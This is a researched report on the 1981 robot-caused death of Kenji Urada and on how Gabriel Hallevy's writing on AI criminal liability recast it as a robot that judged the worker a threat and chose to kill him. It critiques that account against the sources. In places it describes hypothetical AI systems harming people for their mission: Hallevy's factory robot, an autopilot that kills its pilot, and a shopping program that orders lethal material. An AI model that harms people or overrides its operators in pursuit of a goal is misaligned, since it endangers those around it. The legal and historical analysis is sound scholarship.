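# The 1981 death of Kenji Urada and its use in Gabriel Hallevy's work on criminal liability for AI

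## What happened to Kenji Urada in 1981

Gabriel Hallevy is an Israeli criminal lawyer who writes about who should be criminally liable when an artificial intelligence system causes harm. He opened a 2010 article with the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker killed by an industrial robot at a Kawasaki plant in Japan in 1981, and retold the story in his 2013 book *When Robots Kill*. In his account, the robot judged Urada a threat and chose to remove him. That detail matters legally because causing a death is rarely enough on its own for criminal punishment.

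A crime normally has two parts. The external element, or *actus reus*, consists of someone's conduct, the circumstances around it and, for a crime such as homicide, the result. The mental element, or *mens rea*, is the state of mind or fault that went with the conduct, such as intent, knowledge or negligence. If a worker starts a press while a colleague's arm is inside it, the act and the injury are clear, but whether there is a crime depends on whether the worker meant to hurt his colleague, knew the arm was there, or should have looked. If a robot really had identified a man as an obstacle and decided to kill him, one could at least argue that the machine itself had something like a mental element, but any fault has to lie with people if its arm was just moving through stored positions.

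### The accident

Urada was 37 and worked at the Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, in Hyogo prefecture. On 4 July 1981 he went to check a robot that had malfunctioned. The barrier around it had an interlock, a safety device that cuts a machine's power when someone opens the gate or fence. According to a report by the news agency UPI that December, Urada jumped over the barrier instead of opening it, so the power stayed on.

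The robot then started to move, and its arm pinned him against an adjacent machine. Fujimori's (藤森) *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, a Japanese review of the country's robot safety rules, gives the fullest medical detail. It reports that the arm pressed on his back and that he died of ruptured internal organs. It refers to the death as the "Urada case".

Other workers were in the factory but could not stop the robot because they did not know how to operate it. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, investigated a 1984 death at a Michigan die-casting firm and found that co-workers had similar difficulty. They tried several times to release the trapped man with a teach pendant, the hand-held unit for programming the robot. The director of manufacturing finally freed him with a pendant from another robot.

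The public heard nothing about Urada for five months. The circumstances of his death came out on 8 December 1981, after the Hyogo labour standards bureau finished its inquiry. The bureau concluded that the workers were not familiar enough with the machines and that the machines were inadequately regulated. The plant got rid of the robot and put man-high fences around its two remaining robots, which suggests that the old barrier was much lower. The science news site IFLScience describes the old barrier as a chain fence.

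Japan had general safety rules for machinery in 1981 but, as Fujimori explains, none written for robots. In July 1982 the Labour Ministry surveyed a sample of 190 and found six robot accidents from the previous year, including Urada's. In five of them, the arm had struck or caught someone. The ministry added four articles on robots to its safety regulations in 1983. Employers now had to fence off working robots or guard them in an equivalent way, and stop them for inspection and repair unless the work required them to run. Workers who taught or inspected robots had to have special training.

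None of these accounts mentions a prosecution over Urada's death.

### The machine

Kawasaki built the robot under licence from Unimation, the American company that sold the first industrial robots. *Half a century of Kawasaki Robotics* (Kawasaki Heavy Industries, 2018), a company history, dates the licence to October 1968 and the first Kawasaki-Unimate to 1969. That model had five axes of movement and could carry 12 kilograms. Its long arm could extend, retract and swing round, and had a bending wrist at the end. The arm was hydraulic, meaning it was driven by oil under pressure, because electric motors of the time were too weak. The reports on Urada do not name the model that killed him, but it was probably hydraulic too. *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws* (Zyga, 2009) mentions a "powerful hydraulic arm", and Kawasaki did not develop its own large electric robots until 1982.

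The essential components of a Unimate were a servo valve that metered the oil, an encoder that tracked the arm's position, and a magnetic drum that stored data. The robot worked by what engineers call teaching and playback. A worker first moved it through the task and recorded the positions. In operation, the controller read each stored position in turn from the drum and fed oil to the arm until the encoder's reading matched it.

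Every measurement in that loop is of the arm itself. A person in the arm's path has no effect on the loop until the arm touches him. Even then, the controller registers only that the arm has not reached its position, and it responds by applying more pressure. In the 1984 death in Michigan, for example, a hydraulic robot running a 27-step cycle of about a minute stalled against a man's body. Sanderson and colleagues report that it kept pressing on his chest because its program still called for the rest of the movement. Writing several years after Urada's death, they suggested software that would reverse the arm when it hit an obstruction, and mentioned that one American manufacturer had developed such a system.

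Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues (1982), in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA*, a study from the Japanese Labour Ministry's industrial safety institute, counted dozens of detectors on the more advanced robots of the period. These detectors monitored the robot's own control and drive systems. The robot could also stop when it received a fault signal from neighbouring equipment. The Japanese industrial standard that the study cites put playback robots in a different class from "intelligent" robots, which could determine their actions through sensing and recognition.

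Kawaguchi and colleagues list light beams, ultrasound and lasers as ways to detect someone entering the danger area, but say that designing such devices still needed a good deal of research. They conclude that people will be safe around robots only once robots, too, can detect a person approaching and act safely. In December 1982, the ministry's own specialists were still asking for a capacity that, in Hallevy's version, a factory robot already had in July 1981. Judging that a person is a threat would take far more than detecting him.

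### Where the reports conflict

The most important difference between the reports is over what set the arm moving. Press stories in 1981 and 1982, relying on Japanese officials, said that Urada had apparently hit the "on" switch by accident. Zyga writes instead that Urada, in his haste, "failed to completely turn it off". Fujimori places the case in a familiar pattern in which a robot or its linked equipment develops a fault, a worker goes in to deal with it, and the robot suddenly resumes normal operation.

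An anonymous case in the 1982 institute study may explain how both press versions arose. A worker noticed trouble in a shaving machine, a machine tool linked to a robot. He turned off the switch that connected the two, adjusted the machine by hand, and turned the switch back on. The robot's arm, which had been on standby behind him, extended fully and crushed him between the machines. If this was Urada, he had only cut the robot's link to the machine, not shut the robot down completely, and he started it himself. But the match is an inference, because Kawaguchi and colleagues give no name, date or factory for the case and mention no fence.

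Their explanation of why such accidents happen is useful whichever case was Urada's. A robot that is standing still may be switched off or waiting for a condition to be met, and the two can look the same to someone nearby. If it is waiting, an operator's start button, a limit switch tripped by a workpiece, or a signal from the machine alongside can set it moving. The worker has no warning, and if the arm comes from behind, even a slow one can trap him before he gets away. Every version of Urada's death fits this description, because in each one a switch or signal started a movement that somebody had programmed earlier.

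Reports also differ on the injuries. The Associated Press reported that the robot stabbed Urada in the back, while later accounts say it crushed him. Fujimori's summary describes ruptured organs and pressure on the back, which fit crushing much better, although the end of a robot's arm driven into a man's back could easily have been reported as a stabbing. One headline of the period also placed the death in Tokyo. The plant was in Akashi, more than 400 kilometres away, and the mistake may have come from the dateline on foreign agency copy.

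More colourful language, describing a robot as if it had a temper, appeared in print less than a year after the accident and 28 years before Hallevy's article. *Beware of robots!* (1982), a June item in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, repeated a London *Daily Telegraph* story that a robot in a Japanese car factory "went beserk recently and killed a man". It did not name the victim, and Urada is only the most likely candidate. The item reported on a safety guide from a British trade association and the Health and Safety Executive, which the paper presented as a means "to keep robots subservient".

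### Robert Williams

Guinness World Records, in *First human killed by a robot*, gives that record to Robert Williams, who died aged 25 on 25 January 1979 at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. UPI wrongly reported in December 1981 that Urada was the first, and many writers have repeated the error.

The robot in that case was part of a storage system several storeys high, in which one-ton vehicles with mechanical arms carried castings to and from the shelves. According to one report the robot was giving wrong stock readings, and according to another it was too slow. Williams climbed into the racks to fetch parts by hand, and one of the vehicles struck him from behind. HowStuffWorks notes that no alarm warned him of the approaching arm, and that the system could not change its behaviour when a person was near.

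Williams's family sued. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* recounts that in 1983 a jury deliberated for two and a half hours and ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay $10 million. The award rose to $15 million the next year, and Litton eventually settled for an undisclosed sum without admitting negligence. It then tried to recover its costs from Ford, arguing that Ford had not sent Williams to the training Litton provided and had let him into the racks without locking the system off, but the Michigan courts refused.

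The family brought a civil suit, claiming compensation for negligent design and failure to warn, and nobody stood trial for a crime. Civil negligence is related to negligence as the mental element of an offence, but a verdict on the first does not settle the second. The lawsuit still depended on who designed the system, who warned the workers about it, and who let a man into its path while it was running. Anyone investigating criminal fault would have to answer the same questions.

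Safety specialists overlooked Williams too. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a notice from the CDC, the US public health agency, called the 1984 Michigan death the first documented case in the United States. Urada may not have been the first in Japan, either. In 1987 a Labour Ministry official told the Associated Press that robots had killed ten people there in the past nine years, a period that began in about 1978. The Los Angeles Times ran the story as *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*.

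### Four deaths in Japan

By the middle of the 1980s Urada had become one item in a short list. Sanderson and colleagues took four Japanese deaths from a 1983 publication by Altamuro and set them beside the one they had investigated in Michigan. Three of the four closely resemble cases in the 1982 institute study:

| Sanderson and colleagues | Kawaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A repairman climbs a safety fence while the robot is operating, and the robot pushes him into a grinding machine | No matching case |
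| A worker climbs over a conveyor to remove a defective part, and the robot squeezes him to death | A worker lifts a faulty part off a conveyor while the robot is still; a limit switch probably trips, and the arm pins him from behind |
| A worker steps between a planer and a robot, restarts the robot before he is clear, and it crushes him | A worker adjusts a shaving machine, switches the robot link back on, and the arm crushes him |
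| One worker starts a welding robot while another is within its reach | An operator presses start without checking that a colleague is clear of a welding robot |

The repairman in the first row seems to be Urada, because of the fence. But the worker in the third row also seems to be him, and "planer" could be a loose translation of "shaving machine". The two rows could well describe one death that reached the English-language literature by two routes, in which case there were three Japanese deaths rather than four.

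Sanderson and colleagues thought the five deaths were strikingly similar. The men were experienced and trained. They had entered the robot's working area to fix a problem they had noticed, and had broken or bypassed a safety measure in doing so, knowingly or not. The robot hit them from behind and pushed them against other equipment. Five cases, one of which may be a duplicate, are too few to generalise much from. But Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012), using later and larger evidence in *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis*, also found that robot accidents in Japan most often happened when people entered the working area for maintenance or inspection.

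There was less agreement about who or what was to blame. A 1985 Reuters story in the Los Angeles Times, *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, reported that the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, attributed most robot mishaps to human error. The story cited a 1981 accident in Japan in which a robot crushed a mechanic against a processing machine. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety Principles for Industrial Robots* (2011) instead refers to Japanese investigations that traced more than half of robot accidents to faults in the control system's electronic circuits, and less than 20 per cent to human error. It concludes that careful behaviour cannot protect workers from such faults, and that designers and operators have to provide technical safeguards. Kawaguchi and colleagues had attributed about half of a small set of 18 near-misses to robot faults and half to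 human actions. Six of the ten deaths in the ministry official's 1987 count came from unexpected movements, such as a robot turning left instead of right.

Urada's own case falls partly on each side. He went over a barrier that would have cut the power if he had opened it, and by most accounts he started the robot himself. But he was there because the robot had malfunctioned, and the labour bureau's findings concerned workforce training and the regulation of the machines.

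## How Hallevy retold the death, 2010 to 2015

Nothing in the reports from the 1980s suggests that the robot detected Urada, let alone judged him. Hallevy does not seem to have used those reports. His footnotes cite a 2009 paper on robot safety, whose wording closely follows a 2006 magazine article.

### From a magazine to a law journal

The Economist's *Trust me, I'm a robot* (2006), an article about preventing household and office robots from injuring people, opened with Urada's death. He had climbed over a safety fence to do maintenance and, in his haste, had not switched the robot off properly. "Unable to sense him", the arm kept working and "accidentally pushed the engineer into a grinding machine". The article said the accident would not have happened in a world where robots obeyed Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that forbid them to harm people. It also cited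 Blay Whitby, an AI specialist at the University of Sussex, who cautioned that the laws would require a human-like intelligence that robots still lacked.

Three years later, Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun discussed the case in a paper on safety for next-generation robots in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. In their account, Urada "entered a restricted safety zone" and failed to turn the robot off completely, and the arm pushed him into "some adjacent machinery". Zyga repeated the passage in her news article that June.

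The passage is almost certainly a paraphrase of The Economist. Both texts use the phrase "in his haste", both call Urada a factory worker and then an engineer, and both describe him as the first recorded victim "to die at the hands of a robot". But the paraphrase leaves out "unable to sense him" and "accidentally". Someone who read only the 2009 version would still understand that this was an industrial accident, but not that the robot had no way to detect a person.

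*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, *Akron Intellectual Property Journal*, 2010) opens with the same death, without naming Urada or Kawasaki. The victim is "a 37-year-old Japanese employee of a motorcycle factory", killed by an "artificial-intelligence robot" working near him. In Hallevy's account, the robot "erroneously identified" the man as a threat to its mission. It then "calculated" that pushing him into an adjacent machine was the "most efficient way to eliminate this threat". With its hydraulic arm, it "smashed the surprised worker into the operating machine, killing him instantly", then "resumed its duties with no one to interfere with its mission". Hallevy adds, "Unfortunately, this is not science fiction", and asks who is to be held liable.

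*Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (Hallevy, 2018), a Turkish translation published with Hallevy's consent, reproduces his footnotes. The first note on the case cites Weng, Chen and Sun, pages 267 to 273, as the basis for the facts. Two more notes refer back to the same paper, one after the sentence in which the robot identifies the threat and calculates how to remove it, and the other after the statement that the worker died instantly. The robot's return to work has no note of its own.

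Hallevy therefore cites a paper for the robot's reasoning, but the paper's account of the death, as Zyga repeats it, does not include that reasoning. His notes give only a page range, so a reader who wanted to check the detail about the threat would have had to search all of it.

The closing question, about who is responsible, is also harsher in the translation, which has "cold-blooded and planned murder" where the English text in circulation has only "this killing". The translator may have chosen the stronger words, or they may come from another version of Hallevy's text.

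### The three versions compared

| Detail | The Economist, 2006 | Weng, Chen and Sun, 2009, as repeated by Zyga | Hallevy, 2010 | What Hallevy did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Kenji Urada, 37, factory worker and "engineer" | The same | An unnamed employee, 37 | Left out the name |
| Workplace | A Kawasaki plant | A Kawasaki plant | A motorcycle factory | Changed |
| Why he was near the robot | To do maintenance on it | The same | The robot was "working near him" | Left out the maintenance |
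| Barrier | He climbed over a safety fence | He entered a restricted safety zone | No mention | Left out |
| Power | Not switched off properly | Not completely turned off | No mention | Left out |
| Machine | A robot with a powerful hydraulic arm | The same | An AI robot with a "very powerful" hydraulic arm | Added the AI |
| What the robot detected | It could not sense him | No mention | It identified him, wrongly, as a threat | Added |
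| Why the arm pushed him | It kept on working and hit him by accident | The robot was still on | It calculated the most efficient way to eliminate the threat | Added the calculation |
| What he hit | A grinding machine | Adjacent machinery | An adjacent operating machine | Kept, roughly as in 2009 |
| Speed of death | No mention | No mention | Instant | Added |
| Afterwards | No mention | No mention | The robot resumed its duties | Added |
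| Place in history | First recorded victim of a robot | The same | No mention | Left out |

Hallevy removed everything Urada did that helped to cause the accident, from crossing the barrier to leaving the power on. He turned a story about a man's mistake around a machine that could not see him into one in which the worker does nothing and the robot makes the only decision, through a chain of reasoning. These changes matter legally because they remove most of the human conduct that a court would examine and add something that resembles a mental element.

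Some changes are of a different kind. The "motorcycle factory" may just be a way to explain the name Kawasaki, which most people know from motorcycles. Leaving out the claim that Urada was the first person killed by a robot removed an error, since a robot had killed Robert Williams two years earlier. "Surprised" is a reasonable guess about a man whom a robot caught from behind.

The ending of Hallevy's version is harder to reconcile with the accident. Urada's co-workers were present to interfere, though they could not stop the robot. An arm stalled against a body would probably keep pressing rather than return to its work. The plant also later got rid of the machine.

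### The articles and the books

The Akron article was one of "a few articles" that Hallevy published in the United States and Australia in 2010 to open an academic discussion, as he recalls in the preface to *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015). Another, *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, appeared in Syracuse University's science and technology law journal. Its abstract has much in common with the Akron introduction, including the remark that robots used as mere tools were no different from screwdrivers, cars or telephones. Hallevy also asks in the abstract whether robots could become dangerous and answers that "they already are".

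The abstract gives no example to support that answer and does not mention the factory death. In the Akron article, as the Turkish translation shows, Hallevy gives the same answer and cites the incident described above as proof. He was thus using the death both to introduce the subject and as evidence about existing machines.

Hallevy says that each article drew dozens of comments and that he decided to generalise the idea in stages. The first stage was Hallevy (2013), *When Robots Kill*, a 244-page book whose opening chapter is about the emergence of "machina sapiens criminalis", a criminal version of the thinking machine. It was an academic book, but he also wanted it to reach people outside law faculties. In the 2015 preface, he says he restricted it to physical robots that run AI software and commit homicide. This restriction made Urada's death an obvious case to use again, since it involved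 a physical robot and a killing.

Hallevy's larger aim in the 2013 preface was a "comprehensive, general, and legally sophisticated theory" of criminal liability for AI and robotics, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Robots can kill, but can they murder?* (2017). The theory was to cover the manufacturer, the programmer and the user as well as the machine.

The book, which came out three years later from a different publisher, repeats the threat account with only small changes of wording. *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago* (Hale, 2024) quotes the passage without a page number. "This threat" has become "the threat", "by pushing him" has become "to push the worker", and the "adjacent operating machine" is now an "adjacent machine". At the end, the robot resumes its duties "without further interference", where in 2010 there was "no one to interfere with its mission". These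 changes look like copy-editing. The book keeps the identification, the calculation and the word "erroneously", and does not correct the facts.

Hallevy writes that the Washington Post, the Boston Globe and the Chronicle Review reviewed the book, and that some comments he received asked for a complete academic treatment. He wrote the 2015 book in response. It covers software as well as robots, all kinds of offence as well as homicide, and AI systems that are accomplices or mere instruments as well as those that commit the offence. He describes it as a professional textbook that might not suit a wide readership.

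Neither the preface nor the table of contents of the 2015 book mentions the factory death. The examples in the cover text involve more recent technology: an unmanned vehicle in a road accident, an error by a surgical system, and a trading algorithm involved in fraud. Hallevy is also more cautious in the preface than in the opening of the Akron article. He allows that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on technological systems, "at least yet", but argues that this "odd consequence is inevitable" unless the basic definitions of criminal law change.

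Müslüm Fincan, a lawyer in Gaziantep, translated the 2010 Akron article into Turkish for the journal *Küresel Bakış*. He updated a dead link and added a note on the film of *I, Robot*, but left the account of the death unchanged. Hallevy (2019), in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*, restated the three models of liability from his earlier work and mentioned that some of his articles had also appeared in Chinese. In August 2025, a law journal at Sofia University published a version of the Akron article as *The criminal liability of Artificial Intelligence entities*.

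### Where the threat might have come from

In the 2015 preface, Hallevy describes how the articles became books, but he does not discuss this passage or explain how it came to describe the robot as reasoning about the worker. The texts fit several explanations.

He may have misread his source. The 2009 passage no longer included the statement that the robot could not sense people, and it came from a paper about more capable future robots. Someone unfamiliar with factory machinery could have credited the 1981 robot with the abilities of those later robots. Elsewhere in the Akron article, Hallevy readily accepts a strong claim about machine intelligence. In the translation, he reports that IBM scientists had announced an algorithm with the thinking abilities of a cat, citing a web page entitled *"Thinking" Supercomputer Now Conscious as a Cat*. Still, a misreading would more easily explain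 a wrong detail than a whole sequence in which a robot identifies a threat, compares ways to remove it and goes back to work.

Deliberate dramatisation would better account for that sequence, and for words such as "smashed" and "surprised". But Hallevy cannot have originally dramatised the death to reach general readers, because the passage appeared in a specialist law journal three years before the book. His motive more likely came from the article's argument. A few pages after the opening, he sets out five attributes of an intelligent entity, taken from the AI researcher Roger Schank. It can communicate, has knowledge of itself and of the outside world, acts towards goals, and is creative in the sense that it tries something else when its first action fails.

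The robot in the opening fits several of these well. It has a mission, recognises something that could obstruct it, and works out the best response. Hallevy illustrates creativity by contrasting a fly that keeps hitting a window pane with an AI robot that hits the window once and then tries the door. The robot at Akashi, which could only drive its arm towards the next stored position, was much more like the fly. The added details match the definition, but this does not prove that he invented them to fit it. He could also have already pictured robots this way and filled in the story without noticing.

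The problem may have gone beyond one anecdote. In a review of *When Robots Kill*, Charney objects that Hallevy discusses his framework as though it applied to the technology of the time, when AI was not advanced enough for the awareness and volition he describes. She also criticises him for attributing qualities to the existing robots he uses as examples.

The passage may instead have begun as a hypothetical. Law teachers often invent a short set of facts and ask who is liable, and Hallevy's opening has that form, with an unnamed victim and a question at the end. But he published it as fact. He gives the year, cites a source, denies that it is science fiction, and then uses the incident as proof that AI entities are dangerous.

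Hallevy may also have mixed up two deaths. Hale writes that the storage system that killed Robert Williams in 1979 mistook him for an inanimate object that needed to be moved, and that, according to one news report, it kept working for 30 minutes while he lay dead. Hallevy added similar details to Urada's story, in which the robot misidentifies Urada and then carries on undisturbed. The resemblance is only partial, because Hallevy's robot mistakes Urada for a threat to be eliminated, not an object to be moved. Hale was also writing 14 years after the Akron article, and Hallevy's notes on the case cite only Weng, Chen and Sun.

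## Who would be criminally liable under Hallevy's three models

Hallevy ends his opening story by asking who is to be held liable for "this killing". In *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam (2022) ask who answers for a "cold blooded, premeditated murder", citing page 172 of the 2010 article. This suggests that the harsher wording of the Turkish translation came from the journal. That wording points to the robot, because premeditation is a state of mind and the robot is the only character in the story who could have had it.

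### The three models

Hallevy offers three ways to find an offender when a machine causes harm.

| Model | Offender | What a prosecutor must prove | Role of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetration-via-another | The programmer or user | This person intended the offence and used the machine to commit it | Innocent instrument |
| Natural-probable-consequence liability | The programmer or user | They did not plan this offence but should have foreseen it as a natural, probable result of what they did | It carries out the offence, and may be an offender too |
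| Direct liability | The AI system | The system itself met both the external and the mental element | Offender |

Perpetration-via-another comes from the law on people who commit crimes through someone who cannot be guilty. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an article for Australian barristers, gives the example of an adult who induces a young child to do the criminal act. In Hallevy's examples, a programmer writes software that makes a factory robot burn the factory down at night, and an owner orders a servant robot to assault any intruder. The robot performs the physical act and the human supplies the intent, so the robot is legally a tool, like a burglar's screwdriver.

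Natural-probable-consequence liability covers people who did not intend the harm. Hallevy imagines an automatic pilot programmed to protect its mission. When the human pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back, the software treats this as a threat to the mission and kills him, perhaps by cutting off his air. The programmer is negligent because he did not restrict the software from taking human life. Liability is more severe when the programmer intended a different crime. If someone programs a robot to rob a bank and it kills a person who resists, the programmer is also liable for the killing, even for murder.

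Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, find the model's name odd because the doctrine behind it normally applies to someone who is already an accomplice in another crime. They agree that the programmer in a case like the autopilot's could be liable, but say a charge of ordinary negligent homicide would be enough. This matters for Urada's death because nobody at Akashi seems to have been planning a crime.

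Hallevy would add the machine's direct liability to that of the humans rather than replace theirs with it. In the abstract of the version published in Sofia in 2025, Hallevy still says that the models can apply separately or in combination.

Hallevy does not seem to return to the factory death when he applies the models, although *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) lists it as Hallevy's example of the second model. The autopilot case is very similar, since the machine also identifies a man as a threat to its mission and acts to eliminate him.

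### If the death was an accident

Hallevy does not apply his models to the Urada case in detail, so the two applications below are this report's analysis, not his conclusions. They use the general offence names found in the mostly American law that he and his critics cite, but a Japanese prosecutor would have used Japan's own code.

On the accident account, in which the arm ran through its stored movements, Hallevy would probably accept that the robot performed the external element. Giannini's study of the legal debate, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explains that Hallevy counts any physical movement as conduct, however simple the machine. He rejects the older requirement of a willed bodily movement. Many criminal lawyers keep that requirement, which excludes convulsions from criminal acts, so in their view the robot did not act at all.

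The mental element is missing on either view, because the robot had no means of detecting Urada, so it was not aware of him and could not have aimed at him. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam repeat Hallevy's illustration of a spider, which can act but cannot form a guilty mind, and the same was true of the robot. Direct liability therefore fails. Perpetration-via-another also fails, because nobody used the robot to kill Urada.

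That leaves negligence. Hallevy treats the manufacturer, the programmer and the user as separate candidates for liability, but at Akashi they largely overlap, because Kawasaki built the robot and employed the man it killed. The "programmer" was whoever had taught the arm its positions, and there is no sign that this person did anything wrong. A prosecutor would have had a stronger case against the managers responsible for the barrier, which Urada could jump, and for the training, which the labour bureau found inadequate.

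The managers would have had a reasonable defence. They had fitted an interlock, and a court could hardly blame them for not installing a device to detect people when such devices still needed research. Reckless homicide would be even harder to prove. It requires that someone actually foresaw a substantial and unjustified risk of death and went ahead anyway, and none of the reports shows that anyone did.

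Urada's own conduct would also have helped the defence. Abbott and Sarch note that manslaughter requires the death to be at least a reasonably foreseeable type of consequence, and the managers could have argued that they did not expect an experienced worker to jump a safety barrier. But workers take shortcuts to deal with stoppages, and a barrier exists partly to stop them, so this argument might not have defeated a charge of negligent homicide.

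A safety offence would have been the easiest to prove, particularly one of strict liability, which requires no mental element. But it is hard to find a rule that Kawasaki broke. Before the robot rules of 1983, a prosecutor could have relied only on the general machinery rules, and a barrier with an interlock might have satisfied them.

### If the robot judged him a threat

On the threat account, the case for direct liability depends almost entirely on two verbs. "Identified" implies awareness, because the robot has taken in a fact about its surroundings and classified it. "Calculated" implies purpose, because the robot compares possible actions and picks one for its result. Direct liability requires both awareness and purpose, and the accident account includes neither.

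Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, Abbott and Sarch suggest a test for purpose that separates Hallevy's robot from the real one. They ask whether a system monitors conditions and adjusts its behaviour to make an outcome more likely. Hallevy's robot seems to pass. The real robot was adjusting towards a stored position when its controller applied more pressure against whatever blocked the arm, and it would have pushed just as hard against a crate. That adjustment might still make it appear to pass.

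Even on Hallevy's account, in which the robot wanted to remove a threat, the killing may not be murder, because he does not say that the robot knew the threat was a human being or expected him to die. Abbott and Sarch discuss a self-driving car that hits pedestrians because fewer pedestrians means fewer shadows on the road. They suspect that a court would call this intentional, since hitting people is the car's means to its goal. The same reasoning applies if the robot meant to kill the worker to protect its mission. If it only meant to push him aside, his death could have been a side effect it never considered, and the offence would be a lesser one.

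The robot's programmer and the employer using it could still be criminally liable. A programmer who programmed it to protect its mission without forbidding it to hurt anyone would be negligent in the same way as the autopilot's programmer. An employer who knew that the robot could treat workers as threats but still put it beside them might be reckless. Both would have a better defence if the robot had learned this response on its own. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, point out that neither the makers nor the users of a self-teaching machine can foresee everything it may do.

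Hallevy left out the fence, the power switch and the maintenance job. In his version, the worker therefore shares none of the blame, and a prosecutor would have little basis for a case about safety.

### Hallevy's argument for machine liability

The case for direct liability does not start from the factory. Put as premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Criminal law makes an offender liable when the defined elements of an offence are present, and asks for nothing more.
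2. The offender does not have to be human, since corporations can already commit crimes.
3. A machine can meet both the external and the mental element.
4. So a machine that meets them is criminally liable, unless lawmakers change the definitions.

Abbott and Sarch quote the central claim of Hallevy's 2010 article, that once an AI entity meets every element of an offense, "there is no reason to prevent imposition of criminal liability upon it".

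Most of the dispute is over the third premise. Giannini describes how Hallevy defends it in his 2015 book. Hallevy divides awareness into two steps, taking in facts through the senses and forming a general picture from them. In his view, a robot guard completes both steps when it detects a movement, asks who is there and checks the voice and face against its memory, and unlike a human guard it never falls asleep. On intent, courts may presume that a human defendant intended a result if he acted knowingly and foresaw it as very probable. Hallevy argues that a machine that can estimate probabilities and act on them can satisfy the same presumption.

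In the 2015 preface, Hallevy calls the conclusion "odd and weird", and says it is "inevitable" only if the basic definitions stay as they are. A reader could agree and see this as a reason to change the definitions.

"Inevitable" is still too strong. Abbott and Sarch point out that a court can only charge and convict something that has legal personality, which AI systems did not have. Hallevy could reply that corporations once lacked it too. But lawmakers and courts had to decide to treat corporations as persons. They could decide not to do the same for machines, which would then remain outside criminal law without any change to it.

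### Is recognising something the same as being aware of it?

Ahern (2015), in *International criminal law and autonomous weapons*, quotes Hallevy's definition of knowledge as "the sensory reception of factual data and the understanding of that data". A light beam across a factory gate meets the first half of this definition, because it detects that something has crossed and can stop a machine in response, but few people would say it knows a man has come in. Whether the robot had knowledge therefore depends on whether it understood the data, and the account in which it identified Urada as a threat gives little evidence of understanding beyond the word "identified".

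Hallevy could draw on Abbott and Sarch, whose approach treats a system as knowing a fact if it behaves in enough of the ways that go with knowing it, such as giving the right answer when asked and revising its plans when the fact turns out to be false. He could add that juries already infer what human defendants know from their behaviour, since they cannot observe their thoughts directly. This is a good reply for a machine whose behaviour experts can examine, but there is very little evidence of how the robot in the story behaved. It made a mistake about the worker, and we never learn whether it would have stopped if something had corrected it.

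Ying Hu also supports robot liability but would probably reject Hallevy's example. Giannini reports that Hu criticises Hallevy for not describing in detail what kind of robot should be liable. Hu requires a robot that can make morally relevant decisions, communicate them to humans, and act without immediate supervision. Hallevy's factory robot acts unsupervised, but it considers only efficiency and does not communicate with humans.

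### Does it make sense to blame a machine?

Meeting the definition of intent may not be enough for guilt. Abbott and Sarch describe a broader objection that criminal law exists to condemn culpable wrongdoing, and a machine that cannot weigh reasons cannot be culpable. They answer that legal culpability means showing too little regard for interests the law protects, judged by conduct rather than private feeling. An AI could show this if its makers had built it to take account of human interests and legal requirements and it then acted inconsistently with them. Hallevy could adopt this answer, but it does not obviously cover his own example. A robot that had only ever been given a mission would not have been built to take account of human life, so it could not show too little regard for it in this sense.

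Simmler and Markwalder (2018), in *Guilty Robots?*, treat guilt as something society attributes to people, not a fact it discovers inside them. In their view, punishment keeps a norm stable after someone has broken it. We go on insisting that a person who broke a norm should have obeyed it, whereas we usually just change our expectations when a thing disappoints us. They conclude that nobody would declare a robot guilty given the technology of the time, although this could change if people came to treat robots as equals in social life.

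Kawasaki's response to the death fits the second pattern. By removing the robot and fencing off the others, the company changed what people could expect of the machines rather than insisting that the robot should have behaved better. Hallevy's best reply is that Simmler and Markwalder leave open the possibility of machine guilt. If guilt is a social attribution, a machine's lack of free will or consciousness does not permanently rule it out.

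Punishment is a further problem because it normally involves something unpleasant, and Abbott and Sarch assume that AI systems feel nothing. They suggest that a court might convict a machine even if it could not truly punish it. According to Giannini, Hallevy accepts that retribution and deterrence are useless against machines themselves. He relies on rehabilitation, which would mean retraining the system, and on incapacitation as a last resort. But the Akashi plant incapacitated its robot without a trial. If an owner or safety regulator can do this, a conviction must add something else, such as public condemnation, and Hallevy needs to explain why condemning a machine is worthwhile.

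### Do human defendants already cover the death?

Abbott and Sarch think the strongest case for punishing AI is a "Hard AI Crime", in which a machine does something criminal and no identifiable person is criminally at fault. They imagine a shopping program for Harvard students that unforeseeably learns to buy radioactive material and has it sent to student housing, where people die. Its programmers took reasonable care, so the usual offences do not apply to them.

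On the accident account, Urada's death was not a Hard AI Crime. Any criminal fault lay with people, and the robot did no wrong that could be punished. The death could be a Hard AI Crime on the threat account, but only if nobody could have foreseen that the robot would attack a worker. Hallevy does not say whether anyone could have.

Hallevy's reply to the general objection is that machine liability would add to human liability, not replace it. Abbott and Sarch offer him some support, arguing that the law should not chase every tiny lapse by a developer just so it can always find a human to blame. But they oppose punishing AI. They prefer modest new offences for people, a registered "Responsible Person" for a system, and wider civil liability, because these would bring most of the same benefits with less disruption. Schultz (2025), in *Personhood, Crimes and Criminal Liability in the Age of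 Artificial Intelligence*, also sees a difficulty for doctrines based on human intent and voluntary action, but locates it in systems that can act independently of direct human control, a category that excludes a robot repeating recorded movements.

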